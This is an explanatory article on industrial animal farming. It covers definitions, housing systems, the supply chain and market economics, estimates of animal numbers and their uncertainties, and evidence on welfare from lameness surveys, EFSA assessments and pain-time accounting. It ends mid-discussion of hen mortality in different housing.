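# Industrial animal farming as a market outcome for animals without purchasing power

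## What industrial animal farming is and whom its markets serve

Industrial animal farming, also called factory farming, is the raising of animals in large, dense, mostly indoor units designed for low cost per unit of meat, milk or eggs. Most of the land animals on such farms are chickens, with far fewer pigs, turkeys and cattle. The method spread in North America and western Europe in the decades after the Second World War, first with poultry, and is now the usual way to produce food from animals in much of the world. Balzani, List and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Factory Farming in Canada*, a report for the charity World Animal Protection, that farmers raised 76 billion chickens, pigs and cattle this way in 2020. Human buyers have benefited. Chicken, once a dish for special days in many households, is now among the cheapest meats. How the animals fare depends at least as much on how markets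 work as on how kind farmers are.

### Competing definitions

Factory farming has no agreed definition. The closest to an official one is in eCFR's *Concentrated animal feeding operations*, a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations, which sets out the rules of US federal agencies. A lot or building is an "animal feeding operation" if animals are confined and fed there for at least 45 days in any twelve months and no crops or grass grow there in the normal season. The 45 days apply to the site rather than to each animal, so a shed that takes in successive batches of short-lived chickens qualifies. The operation becomes a "concentrated" one, or CAFO, once its number of animals passes a threshold that varies by species. Medium-sized farms count only if their waste reaches public waters or an official designates them as significant polluters.

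The rule is part of water law, and its thresholds are based on manure, with no measure of space per animal. A farm with laying hens is a large CAFO from 82,000 birds if it handles the manure dry and from 30,000 if it handles it as liquid, even if the hens live in identical cages. An open-air cattle feedlot can qualify, as can a closed shed, but the definition does not cover fish farms. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) notes the missing floor area and offers a guess, which is probably right, that few farms above the thresholds give their animals much room. Anthis uses the CAFO definitions in *US Factory Farming Estimates* for lack of anything better, and the often-repeated figure that 99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms is based on them.

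World Animal Protection's 2025 Factory Farming Index ranks 151 countries and uses three characteristics of farms: how densely they are stocked, how many animals they have, and whether the animals lack access to the outdoors. The measure of outdoor access is whether a farm holds a certificate for an outdoor practice such as free range. Stocking density and the number of animals compare with the US rule as follows.

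| Animal | US rule: large CAFO from | US rule: middle band from | Index: farm size above | Index: density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens raised for meat (dry manure) | 125,000 | 37,500 | 37,500 | over 12 per m² indoors and under 1 m² outdoors each |
| Laying hens (dry manure) | 82,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | over 9 per m² indoors and under 4 m² outdoors each |
| Pigs (in the US rule, 55 lb or more) | 2,500 | 750 | 750 | under 12 m² outdoors each |
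| Dairy cows | 700 | 200 | 200 | none |
| Beef cattle | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | none |

The index's size limits equal the lower limits of the US middle size bands, so the two definitions differ less on size than they seem to. The index's main addition is a density limit, which can give a different result from size. A farm with 30,000 meat chickens on dry litter, kept at 17 per square metre, is too small for the US middle band and the index's size test but well over the index's density limit. The definition in Balzani and colleagues' glossary is broader still. It includes grazing cattle if they feed into large integrated supply chains, and it also makes a judgement, stating that such production does not acknowledge animals' sentience.

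Cooper, head of farm animals at the RSPCA, a British animal charity, argues in *Large-scale farming and animal welfare* that the care animals receive matters more than the size of the farm, which is a case against using head counts at all. This seems largely correct from the animal's side, since a hen experiences the other 80,000 only through crowding, noise, air and disease. The definitions still use head counts mainly because governments collect them.

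### Cages, crates and sheds

What the animals do experience is their housing. Confinement here means housing that restricts movement, and it takes a handful of standard forms.

A **battery cage** is a small wire cage with a sloping floor, a feed trough along the front and no furniture, stacked in tiers inside a building. The European Union's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999) required at least 550 cm² per hen, less than a sheet of A4 paper (624 cm²), and a height of 40 cm over most of the cage. It banned these cages from 2012. Hens elsewhere can have less space. *Evaluation of physiological functions and production performance in laying hens*, a comparison of housing systems at a University of Tokyo research farm, put eleven hens in a cage of about 64 by 61 cm, or 354 cm² each.

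An **enriched cage** is the type of cage that EU law still allows. Each hen must have 15 cm of perch and 750 cm² of space, of which 600 cm² is usable floor, and the cage must have a nest and litter to scratch in. Groups are usually larger than in battery cages. *A Description of Laying Hen Husbandry and Management Practices in Canada* found an average of 42 hens per enriched cage, with about 765 cm² per bird.

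In **cage-free** housing, hens move about a barn or an aviary (a barn with platforms), with or without access to the outdoors. EU rules permit up to four levels and nine hens per square metre of usable area, or 1,111 cm² each. The platforms count as usable area, so a square metre of the building's floor can hold well over nine birds. The US industry's guideline allows less space per hen, 929 cm² (one square foot), according to *Exploring piling behavior in aviary-housed laying hens*, which studied an aviary stocked to that guideline. Cage-free houses can be large. The one in *Perch use by laying hens in a commercial aviary* held 49,677 hens in six long rows of three-tier enclosures, divided by wire gates into sections of about 850 or 1,700 hens.

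Farmers keep breeding sows in two kinds of crate. A **gestation crate**, or stall, holds one pregnant sow between bars, typically in a space about 0.6 m wide and 2 m long, which she nearly fills. *Review of Temporary Crating of Farrowing and Lactating Sows* gives the average length of a full-grown Danish sow as 192 cm, and cites an estimate that the largest sows need a clear width of 153 cm to turn round, though that figure still needs testing on modern breeds. A **farrowing crate** holds the sow when she gives birth. It gives her about the same floor space, with room alongside for the piglets, and farmers use it to keep her from lying on them. It is designed so that she cannot turn round, and she cannot build a nest in it. *Transitioning from crates to free farrowing* puts the likely minimum for a pen in which a sow gives birth loose at 7 m².

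A sow can spend much of her life in the two crates. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Welfare of pigs on farm*, her pregnancy lasts about 116 days, and she moves to the farrowing unit in the last week. Her piglets are weaned at 23 to 34 days on average in EU countries, and she returns to heat within a week. Where farmers use stalls throughout pregnancy, she moves back and forth between the two crates and spends her whole productive life in them, as *Global and Brazilian Scenario of Guidelines and Legislation on Welfare* notes. EU law allows stalls only until the end of the fourth week of pregnancy, after which sows must live in groups, but a sow whose owner uses the full allowance can still spend close to half of each cycle in the two crates. Stalls remain common among large producers in the Americas and in East and South-East Asia. *Management factors affecting gestating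 sows' welfare in group housing systems* lists the reasons as easy insemination, low capital cost, individual feeding and less fighting.

In most Western countries, chickens raised for meat, known as broilers, live uncaged on the litter-covered floor of a **broiler shed**, a long closed building with fans, artificial light and lines of feeders and drinkers. A shed commonly holds tens of thousands of birds. EU law limits the weight of birds per square metre rather than their number. *Higher placement stocking density is associated with increased antibiotic use* gives the ceilings: 33 kg of live bird as a baseline, 39 kg if the farm meets environmental conditions, and 42 kg if it meets further ones, including a cap on mortality. At 42 kg, a square metre holds about 17 birds of 2.5 kg, each with slightly less space than a sheet of A4. Day-old chicks have ample room, but the free floor shrinks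 as they grow, and they reach this density only at the end.

### One chicken, from breeder to shop

A broiler's route to the shop shows who takes part in the market and on what terms. The account below describes the usual arrangement in the United States, which companies have copied in many other countries.

Industrial chicken production starts with breeding companies, two of which, Aviagen and Cobb-Vantress, supply most of the world's broiler breeding stock. They keep the pedigree lines, select them for fast growth and efficient use of feed, and sell young parent birds to integrators. An integrator owns the birds, the feed and the slaughterhouse, and pays farmers under contract to raise the animals. It usually places the parent birds with contract farmers too, who earn a fee for the fertile eggs.

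The eggs go to the integrator's hatchery, where the chicks hatch after 21 days. Within a day or so, a truck takes them to a contract grower, the farmer who will raise them. The grower owns the shed, often with a large bank loan against it, and supplies the labour and usually the power. The integrator owns the birds throughout and supplies the feed, veterinary care and instructions. The grower receives a fee for each pound of live weight he delivers, and many contracts raise or lower that fee depending on how cheaply he turned feed into chicken compared with neighbouring growers.

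When the chickens are around five weeks old, or a few weeks older if the integrator wants heavier birds, a crew catches them and loads them for the integrator's slaughterhouse, where wage workers kill them and cut them up. The integrator owns the chickens until it sells their meat to a supermarket, a wholesaler or a restaurant chain. The supermarket sells the meat to shoppers, whose money ultimately pays for all the earlier steps. The chicken's share is feed, water, warmth and medicine, which the integrator records as costs.

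Some supply chains divide ownership differently. In some countries, growers buy their own chicks and feed and sell the finished birds. Large egg companies often own the sheds as well as the hens, and beef cattle may be sold several times while alive. In all of these chains, the animal is property, and people pay for it to get its meat, milk, eggs or young.

### Buyers, prices and bystanders

**Purchasing power is** money or property that a being can use to bid for what it wants, and so affect prices and production. Chickens have none, while shoppers have some and supermarkets and integrators have a great deal.

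Economists call a market **competitive** when many buyers and sellers trade much the same good and none of them can move the price alone. A producer in such a market is a **price-taker**. If a farmer with ordinary eggs asks a few cents more than the going rate, buyers go to the next farmer. If he asks less, he earns less than he could have, since he could have sold all his eggs at the going rate. He can still control his costs. Real meat markets fit this definition only in part, because integrators are few and large, and a grower may have only one or two within trucking distance.

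**Willingness to pay** is the most money a person would give up for a stated change. A shopper who would pay up to 50 cents more for a dozen cage-free eggs has a willingness to pay of 50 cents. The amount depends on both how much she cares and how much money she has, so a rich person can offer more for something she mildly wants than a poor person can offer for something he needs. A hen may want to leave her cage far more than the shopper wants her out of it, but the hen has no money to offer.

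An **externality** is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and is not included in its price. Manure that washes into a river is the textbook case, because a town downstream gets dirty water but has no part in the price that the integrator and the supermarket agree on. The US rule on CAFOs is meant to control that kind of cost. A hen's discomfort also fits the definition if "someone" can mean a hen, but economists have traditionally counted only people.

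A **public good** is something everyone can enjoy without paying, so each person is tempted to let others pay. Street lighting is the usual example, and the treatment of animals can work the same way. If a million people would be glad to know that fewer hens live in cages, all of them get that satisfaction no matter who paid for the change, and each can keep buying cheap eggs.

Infants and pet dogs have no money, but markets still serve them because parents and owners spend heavily on their behalf. People who spend money on a farmed animal, however, are buying its body or what its body yields. Farmers have a financial reason to make it comfortable only when comfort raises the yield or when some buyer cares enough to pay extra for it. Otherwise only law or a farmer's conscience protects the animal, and a farmer who spends more for reasons of conscience still has to sell at the going price.

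## How many animals are kept this way

People killed about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*. Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates, compiles the numbers that governments report to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). On any one day, farms hold about a third as many animals. The share of animals on factory farms depends a good deal on whether it is calculated from the number killed in a year or the number alive on a given day.

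### Animals killed in a year and animals alive at one time

If the farmed population is steady, the number of animals alive at one time equals the number killed in a year multiplied by the length of a life in years. For example, a farmer might have a shed that holds 20,000 broilers, each of which lives six weeks. He needs a week or two to clean the shed between batches, so he raises about seven batches a year. He sends about 140,000 chickens to slaughter in a year but never has more than 20,000 at once.

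The same method gives a first guess for the world. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* (2023) puts the number of chickens killed in 2021 at 73.8 billion. If all of them had lived six weeks, about 8.5 billion (73.8 billion × 42 ÷ 365) would have been alive at one time. The real number is much higher, at 19 billion according to Thornton (2019) in an article for the World Economic Forum. Laying hens explain much of the gap because they live for well over a year, and slow-growing village chickens add to it. For cattle, 332 million were slaughtered in 2021, but about 1.5 billion are alive at one time, which implies an average life of roughly four and a half years. Dairy cows, breeding cows and draught oxen raise the average.

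The table's yearly counts of land animals come from Our World in Data and are for 2021, while the numbers alive come from Thornton. The fish figures, explained below, are much rougher.

| Animal | Killed in a year | Alive at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 73.8 billion | 19 billion |
| Ducks | 4.3 billion | – |
| Pigs | 1.4 billion | 1 billion |
| Sheep | 617 million | 1 billion |
| Goats | 501 million | – |
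| Cattle | 332 million | 1.5 billion |
| Farmed fish | 78–171 billion | 39–216 billion |

Faunalytics left ducks out of its totals until 2024, then found that people kill more ducks than sheep, pigs and cattle combined.

The yearly counts are also somewhat too low. According to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*, they exclude the male chicks that the egg industry kills because it has no use for them. They also exclude animals that die of disease or accidents before slaughter.

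Even careful writers confuse the number of animals alive at one time with the number killed per year. In its article on factory farming, Our World in Data claims that including fish more than doubles the number of animals killed per year. It supports this by adding 111 billion fish, an estimate of the number alive at one time, to 75 billion land animals slaughtered in a year. The claim still holds, because the best estimate of farmed fish killed per year is higher than 111 billion.

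### What share live on factory farms

The US estimate has the best data behind it. The US Department of Agriculture's Census of Agriculture, taken every five years, records how many animals live on farms of each size. Anthis, of the US research organisation Sentience Institute, used it to estimate how many animals live on farms that fit the official definition of a CAFO. By this estimate, 99% of all US farmed animals lived on such farms in 2022, including over 99.9% of chickens raised for meat, 99.8% of turkeys, 98.6% of pigs, 98.3% of laying hens and 74.9% of cattle.

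These animals number just over 10 billion. In the 2017 version of the estimate, 8.9 billion of them were meat chickens, or broilers, according to the food news site Green Queen, so broilers make up nearly nine in ten of the animals behind the 99% figure. The total must mainly count animals produced over a year, not animals alive at one time. If 8.9 billion broilers had been alive at once and each had lived six weeks, the United States would have killed 77 billion chickens a year, more than the whole world did in 2021. The 99% figure is hard to dispute for broilers, at least as a statement about farm size. The cattle figure is more open to question, because it includes animals in feedlots even if they spent most of their lives on grass.

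No comparable census exists for the world. Anthis and Anthis, in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Sentience Institute, 2019), estimate that 31 billion farmed land animals are alive at one time and that 74% of them, about 23 billion, are on factory farms. For the share they relied heavily on the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, and they warn that its method is unclear, so nobody can say how large the error might be. Our World in Data found three-quarters reasonable because the global share should be lower than the American one, but this is a weak test, since 50% would pass it too.

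Anthis and Anthis also estimated that 39 to 216 billion farmed fish are alive at one time and treated virtually all of them as factory-farmed. On that basis, over 90% of farmed fish and land animals combined are factory-farmed, or 94% using the central estimate of 111 billion fish. Fish are 78% of the animals in this widely quoted figure, so it depends more on how fish are classified than on what is known about chickens or pigs. Fish farming has no standard definition of a factory farm, and Anthis and Anthis say data on conditions are limited. If half the fish lived in ponds too thinly stocked to count as factory farms, the combined share would drop from 94% to about 55%.

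The Factory Farming Index gives a total of 76 billion animals produced during 2020. According to World Animal Protection's *Factory Farming* (2025), the press release for the index, farmers in China, Brazil, the United States and Indonesia raised 46% of them.

The length of the animals' lives explains most of the apparent conflict between the yearly figure of 76 billion and the figures of 23 billion and 74%. If one farm keeps 1,000 broilers in a shed and another keeps 1,000 cattle that each live four years on pasture, half of the animals are in the shed on any given day. Over a year, however, the shed can produce about 8,700 chickens and the pasture only 250 cattle, so 97% of the year's animals come from the shed. Grazing cattle, sheep and goats therefore make up a substantial share of the animals alive at any time but almost none of a yearly total. For 23 billion living animals to yield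 76 billion a year, they would need to live about sixteen weeks on average. That is rather long for a population made up mostly of broilers, but possible once hens and slower-growing breeds are included.

The figure of 76 billion factory-farmed animals in 2020 still looks too high. Our World in Data's counts for 2021 add up to 75.5 billion chickens, pigs and cattle killed worldwide, including those from backyards and small farms. The 2020 figure would mean that no animals were raised any other way, unless it includes animals that slaughter statistics miss, such as birds that die in the shed. Our World in Data roughly estimates that more than 60 billion chickens are factory-farmed each year, based on a guess that 90% of chickens live on such farms. A figure between 60 and 75 billion land animals a year is easier to defend than either end of that range.

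### Why the fish numbers are so uncertain

Governments report land animals to the FAO by both number and weight, but they report fish only by weight, so researchers have to estimate the number by dividing the tonnage by the weight of a typical fish. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, did this species by species and country by country. They searched the internet for the sizes at which farmers slaughter their fish and found 237 sizes in 159 documents. Where a government had surveyed its fish farms, they used its figure. Otherwise they preferred sizes from the same country, then from the species' largest producer, then from anywhere else.

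Researchers estimating the number of farmed fish found weights for 91 species, which make up 81% of the tonnage. Much of the rest sits in vague FAO categories such as "Freshwater fishes nei" (not elsewhere included), for which they extrapolated from related species. The uncertainty is large even for well-known fish. Most farmed barramundi sold in Asia weigh between 500 and 900 grams, so a tonne of them could contain 1,100 to 2,000 fish. For grass carp, one of the most common farmed species, Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* gives a range of 1.4 to 6.2 billion fish slaughtered in 2022.

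Mood and colleagues estimate that farmers killed 124 billion fish in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion, not counting fish that died before harvest. Fishcount, where Mood works, has since published an estimate of 130 billion for 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. Mood's three colleagues work for Compassion in World Farming, a campaigning charity, so they have an interest in a high estimate. But the study passed peer review and explains its method step by step, and even its lowest figure is about as large as the number of farmed land animals killed each year.

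Fishcount's estimate of living farmed fish, based on 2015 data, is 73 to 180 billion. The Sentience Institute's estimate is not an independent check, because it also starts from Fishcount's slaughter numbers.

### Growth since 1961

In 1961, when FAO records begin, the world killed about two chickens per person, according to Our World in Data (2025). With a population of three billion, that was roughly six billion chickens. The world now kills about nine per person each year, and the population is much larger. Faunalytics' *Worldwide Animal Slaughter Statistics* gives a figure of 47 billion chickens slaughtered in 2004, which had risen by more than half by 2021. Over the same period, the number of ducks slaughtered nearly doubled, while the number of pigs rose by about 8% and cattle by about 14%.

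The number of farmed animals has grown faster than meat output because buyers have moved from large animals to small ones. Poultry supplied 12% of the world's meat in 1961 and a third by 2019, according to Thornton's World Economic Forum article (2019), while beef's share nearly halved over about fifty years. FAO's *World production of meat, main items* (2024) shows that from 2000 to 2022, chicken rose from 25% to 34% of all meat, while pork fell from 38% to 34% and beef from 24% to 19%.

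The figures below show the number of animals per tonne of meat. They are approximate because they take world output as 360 million tonnes and combine the shares for 2022 with slaughter numbers for 2021. The fish figures are for 2019 and use live weight, while those for the other animals use carcass weight.

| Animal | Output, million tonnes | Animals killed | Animals per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
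| Cattle | 68 | 332 million | 5 |
| Pigs | 122 | 1.4 billion | 11 |
| Chickens | 122 | 73.8 billion | 600 |
| Farmed fish | 56 | 124 billion | 2,200 |

Replacing a kilogram of beef with a kilogram of chicken adds over a hundred times as many animals to the slaughter count as it removes. If people worldwide had eaten the same total amount of meat in 2022 but with the mix of meats from 2000, farmers would have raised nearly 20 billion fewer chickens and about 250 million more pigs and cattle.

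The gap between chicken and beef is smaller when measured by time spent on the farm. Six hundred chickens living six weeks each live about 69 years in total. With 1.5 billion cattle alive at a time, a tonne of beef corresponds to about 22 years of cattle life, and some of those years belong to dairy cows. The ratio falls from more than a hundred to one to about three to one, which still favours beef. This comparison is fairer for anyone who thinks the length of a bad life matters as well as the number of lives.

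Fish farming has grown faster than meat production. Mood and colleagues report that its output rose 6.5-fold between 1990 and 2019 and the number of fish ninefold, so the average farmed fish became smaller. Asia accounted for 88% of the extra tonnage, and China alone for 47%. Africa had the fastest relative growth, 29-fold from a very low base.

### Where growth is now

The number of land animals killed rose by about 1.85% in 2024, more than twice as fast as the human population. China kills the most, nearly twice as many as the United States, which is second. Faunalytics finds that slaughter is rising for almost every species on almost every continent. The main exception is cattle, whose slaughter is flat in many places and falling in Europe. The number of chickens killed per person is rising slightly everywhere except in Africa, where it is about level. Pig numbers fell sharply in 2019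 and 2020, when swine fever spread through Asia, then recovered and now seem to be levelling off.

These counts measure production rather than consumption. Denmark, for example, slaughters 2.4 pigs a year per resident because it exports so much pork.

World meat output rose by 2.5% in 2025 to 387 million tonnes, and poultry by 3.7% to 156 million tonnes, its fastest growth since 2019, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Pigs and poultry driving global meat production* (2026), which reports on an FAO review. Poultry therefore supplied about 60% of the increase. If all the extra poultry were chickens of the usual size, that would be more than three billion more birds in one year. OECD's *Meat* reports that the world ate more poultry and pork and less beef in 2025.

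### Shrimps and insects

Farmed shrimps may outnumber every animal mentioned so far. Vegan Sustainability's *Fish farming plumbs new depths*, an article on a campaigning site, cites Fishcount's estimate that farmers killed 210 to 530 billion shrimps and prawns in 2017, along with 43 to 75 billion crayfish, crabs and lobsters. The lower figure for shrimps is close to the yearly number of farmed land animals and farmed fish combined. Like the fish numbers, the shrimp estimate is based on tonnages and typical weights, and it has the same weaknesses.

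Farmers also raise insects, mainly fly larvae and mealworms for animal feed. No official worldwide count exists. A larva weighs a fraction of a gram, so a thousand tonnes can contain several billion.

The evidence that shrimps can suffer is weaker than the evidence for fish, and the evidence for insects is weaker still. Either group could far outnumber the chickens and fish if added to the totals, though the case that they feel anything is much weaker. British law has treated shrimps, crabs and lobsters as sentient since 2022, but most countries' laws do not mention shrimps.

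## How badly the animals fare, and how it is measured

Counts of animals don't measure how good or bad their lives are. Researchers assess this using the animals' health, the behaviour their housing prevents, the effort they make to get what they want, and estimates of how long they spend in pain. They have studied chickens and pigs most closely, fish much less, and shrimps hardly at all.

### Lame chickens

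*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey, commissioned by the British government, of how well broilers walk on commercial farms. Five companies that together produced over half of the country's chicken took part, and two other large ones declined. Vets with five days' training visited 176 randomly chosen flocks about three days before slaughter. They watched at least 250 birds walk in each flock and scored each bird from 0 (completely normal) to 5 (unable to stand). They returned to 30 of the flocks after the farmer had sent some of the birds to slaughter and left the rest to grow.

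At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of the birds scored 3 or higher, and 3.3% scored 4 or 5, meaning they could barely walk or could not stand. Only 2.2% had a perfect score. All five companies had a policy of killing severely lame birds, so some of the worst cases had probably been killed before the vets arrived.

A score of 3 is an important threshold because birds at that level can be in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler* cites experiments in which lame broilers chose feed containing a painkiller, and others in which painkillers helped them walk better. Those results are hard to explain unless the birds' legs hurt.

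Flocks varied widely. At the first visits, 8.5% of one company's birds scored 3 or above, compared with between 22.7% and 29.7% at the other four. In Knowles and colleagues' statistical model, a flock's average score worsened by 0.048 with each extra day of age and by 0.013 with each extra kilogram of bird per square metre, and improved by 0.079 with each extra hour of darkness per day. Replacing one of the two main commercial breeds with the other improved the score by 0.24. A farmer would have to cut stocking density by 18.5 kg per square metre, well over half the survey average, to get the same improvement from space alone.

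Flocks fed dusty or broken pellets also walked better, probably because the birds ate less and grew more slowly. Most of the factors in the model seem to affect walking by changing how fast the birds grow, so a farmer who wants healthier legs usually has to accept less meat.

The survey probably understated lameness at the time, because only willing companies took part and it included relatively few of the older birds left after part of a flock had been removed. It is also nearly twenty years old, and newer findings on breed are mixed. *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics* reports that slower-growing broilers walked better than fast-growing ones and had less skin damage on their feet and hocks, but had more abnormalities in the growth plates of their bones. The Danish study *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*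 found leg disorders in more than 10% of the broilers that died or were put down on farms, with no significant difference between production types. The link between fast growth and poor walking is well supported, but the share of today's broilers that are lame is less certain.

### What hens and sows cannot do

A bird with healthy legs may still have no room to walk. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, asks panels of scientists to list the harms in each type of housing and rank them by severity, duration and how many animals they affect. The panels draw on published studies, but the ranking is expert judgement. Where the scientists are less than 90% certain of a conclusion, they state how certain they are.

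In *Welfare of laying hens on farm*, Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) compared cage-free housing with enriched cages. The table shows how much importance they gave each of the main harms.

| Harm | Enriched cage | Indoor cage-free |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted movement | high | slight |
| Little chance to dust-bathe, stretch or flap | high | slight |
| Little chance to forage or explore | high | slight |
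| Bone damage, mainly broken breastbones | high | high |
| Stress from other hens | high | high |
| Skin disorders, mainly from red mites | high | high |
| Wounds and feather loss from pecking, and beak trimming | high | high |

The harms in the first three rows affect every caged hen for as long as she is in the cage. The panel attached no certainty range to this comparison, which means it was at least 90% sure. Measurements also support the comparison. A hen stands about 35 cm tall and needs nearly 50 cm of height to flap her wings, but the EU's old minimum height for a battery cage was 40 cm.

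Moving hens out of cages does not solve the other problems. Their bones break in every system because they lay so many eggs, and a cage-free hen can also break her breastbone by flying into a perch. The panel recommends at most four hens per square metre, while EU rules allow nine in cage-free housing. It was 66–100% certain that four would be enough, and 50–100% certain that a group of more than 30 hens needs at least 80 square metres, an area based on how far hens ranged in a single study.

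EFSA's *Welfare of pigs on farm* reaches a similar conclusion about sows. Bedding and a cleaner floor can help a sow rest in a gestation crate, but she can move about and explore only if the farmer takes her out. For sows giving birth and nursing, the panel found seven highly important harms in farrowing crates and none in individual pens or outdoor paddocks. *Freedom to Move* reports that a crated sow cannot choose a nest site, root, interact normally with her piglets or defecate away from where she lies. Many crated sows also develop shoulder sores.

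### What a hen will work for

Preventing a behaviour harms an animal only if the animal wants to perform it or suffers without it. The simplest way to learn what animals want is to give them a choice. In one experiment that Nielsen and colleagues review, hens could move between compartments with different light levels, and they spent 45% of the lit hours at 5 lux, a quarter of the legal minimum brightness. The hens did not have to work for their choice, so the experiment shows what they preferred but not how strongly.

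In the 1980s Marian Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, applied the economics of consumer demand to animal welfare. In experiments of this kind, a hen has to work for what she gets by pecking a key, squeezing through a narrow gap or pushing a weighted door. The experimenter increases the effort required and records how much the hen still takes. The result can be expressed as an elasticity, which in economics is the percentage change in the amount bought divided by the percentage change in price. Here, effort stands in for price. If the effort rises by 50% and the hen takes 5% less food, her elasticity for food is −0.1. If she takes 60% less of some other good, her elasticity for that good is −1.2. The closer the elasticity is to zero, the less willing she is to give the good up. Researchers usually use food as the standard for comparison, because hens clearly need it.

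Jonathan Cooper and Michael Appleby used weighted doors to measure how hard hens would work to reach a nest or food. Shortly before laying an egg, hens worked at least as hard to reach a nest as they did to reach food after several hours without eating. Battery cages have no nests. *Opinion of Belgian Egg Farmers on Hen Welfare* also cites evidence that hens are highly motivated to reach nest boxes and perches.

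Researchers can also measure what hens will work to avoid. According to Nielsen and colleagues, hens learned to peck to turn off recordings of a commercial poultry house played at 100 decibels. Noise in real hen houses averages closer to 60 decibels, so the experiment shows that hens dislike very loud noise but is weak evidence that they dislike the noise in ordinary sheds.

These experiments show that a hen has demand in the economist's sense, because she works for what she wants and takes less of it as the effort required rises. However, a farmer cannot sell that effort or use it to repay a loan.

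How hard an animal will work for something is an imperfect measure of its interests. A hen works for what she wants at the time. She does not know that months of heavy laying will cause a fracture, so she cannot work to avoid it. A weak hen may also push less hard to reach a nest than a strong one, even if she wants it as much. The results can rank one hen's wants, but they cannot show how her wants compare with a person's, which matters for any attempt to value them in money.

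### Adding up hours of pain

A lameness score and a push on a door are measured in different units, so they cannot be added together. In *Cumulative Pain*, Alonso and Schuck-Paim propose time in pain as a common unit, and they count fear, frustration and other psychological distress as pain. The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research organisation where both work, has applied the method to laying hens.

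Researchers first list the main conditions that hens suffer from. The institute's list includes broken breastbones, pecking wounds, a common infection of the abdomen called egg peritonitis, being unable to nest or forage, and the final catching and transport. For each condition, they estimate how many hours an affected hen spends at each of four levels of intensity:

- **Annoying** pain is unpleasant, but she can ignore it most of the time.
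- **Hurtful** pain is on her mind most of the time. She still eats and forages, but does less of what she wants to do.
- **Disabling** pain takes priority over almost everything else and prevents all enjoyment.
- **Excruciating** pain is normally intolerable even for a few seconds, such as the pain of scalding.

They multiply the hours by the share of hens affected. If a condition causes 10 hours of disabling pain and 70% of hens get it, the average across all hens is 7 hours. They then add up these averages for all the conditions, separately for each of the four levels of pain.

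*Welfare Footprint Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports how much pain the average hen avoids by living in an aviary instead of a battery cage. *Improving hen welfare*, a page on a personal website, gives the same reductions as percentages. The approximate totals in the table come from these figures.

| Intensity | Battery cage | Aviary | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excruciating | 3 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 36 seconds |
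| Disabling | 430 hours | 155 hours | 275 hours |
| Hurtful | 4,060 hours | 1,750 hours | 2,313 hours |
| Annoying | 6,730 hours | 2,090 hours | 4,645 hours |

The battery cage column adds up to about 11,200 hours. The institute assumes that a hen lays for 40 to 60 weeks, or 6,720 to 10,080 hours, so the totals must include some hours more than once. If a hen has a broken breastbone and nowhere to forage, one hour can add two hours to the total.

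The aviary does better at all four levels of pain, so the comparison holds however many annoying hours are counted as equal to one disabling hour, but it does depend on how researchers rate each condition. The forum post also compares the aviary with an enriched cage and lists 1,410 hurtful and 4,065 annoying hours avoided, but no disabling ones. Enriched cages have nests, and the institute rates the frustration of a hen with no nest as disabling, like the worst part of a broken breastbone. Most of the 275 disabling hours seem to depend on that rating. Cooper and Appleby's experiment shows that hens badly want a nest, but not that going without one is as bad as a fracture. With a lower rating, the aviary would still be much better, but mainly because it reduces hurtful and annoying pain.

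The institute chose cautious values to avoid overstating the benefit of aviaries, and readers can change the numbers on its website and see the effect. The totals may also change with the Welfare Footprint Institute's forthcoming book, *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, in which more than 60 scientists cover 140 kinds of experience from hatchery to slaughter.

*Improving hen welfare* reports the institute's comparison of conventional broilers with broilers raised to the European Chicken Commitment, a set of standards that includes slower-growing breeds and more space. The Commitment birds spend 32 fewer hours in disabling pain and 78 fewer in hurtful pain, but 15 more in annoying pain, the mildest level, perhaps because they live longer. Deciding which birds fare better overall requires weighing these levels against each other, though few people would accept 32 hours of disabling pain to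 avoid 15 hours of annoying pain.

### Whether confinement protects the animals

Some vets and farmers argue that confinement is good for animals. The American Veterinary Medical Association, for example, has held that stalls restrict pregnant sows' movement but protect them from fights and let farmers feed each one individually. Sows do fight in groups, and EFSA's *Welfare of pigs on farm* treats the stress of group housing as a serious harm. But it concludes that farmers can reduce this stress at any stage of pregnancy with special mixing pens, a good layout and good feeding.

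*Productivity of mother pigs is lower, and mortality greater* finds that sows are less productive and die at higher rates in countries where farmers still use gestation crates. This counts against the claim that sows need crates to stay healthy, but countries also differ in climate, disease and breeding, so the comparison cannot show that crates cause the higher mortality.

The case for farrowing crates is stronger, because they protect piglets from being crushed. EFSA's panel estimated that if farmers confine the sow for about seven days after birth and then give her more room, as many piglets should survive as with permanent crating. The seven-day figure comes from structured expert judgement, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 16 days. If the sow is loose throughout, more piglets die in pens smaller than 6.6 square metres, but extra space beyond that saves no more of them. The panel expected farms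 to need at least six months to adapt to loose pens, and warned that breeding sows for litters larger than their number of working teats makes progress harder.

The argument over how well hens fare is mostly about death rates. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* lists low mortality and small, stable groups among the advantages of battery cages. Weeks, Lambton and Williams (2016), in *Implications for Welfare, Productivity and Sustainability of the Variation in Reported Levels*, combined data on 3,851 flocks and found that mortality was higher in loose housing than in cages. Free-range flocks made up nearly three-quarters of the data. On average, 10% of their hens had died by 60 to 80 weeks of age, but losses ranged from 0% to 69.3% between flocks.

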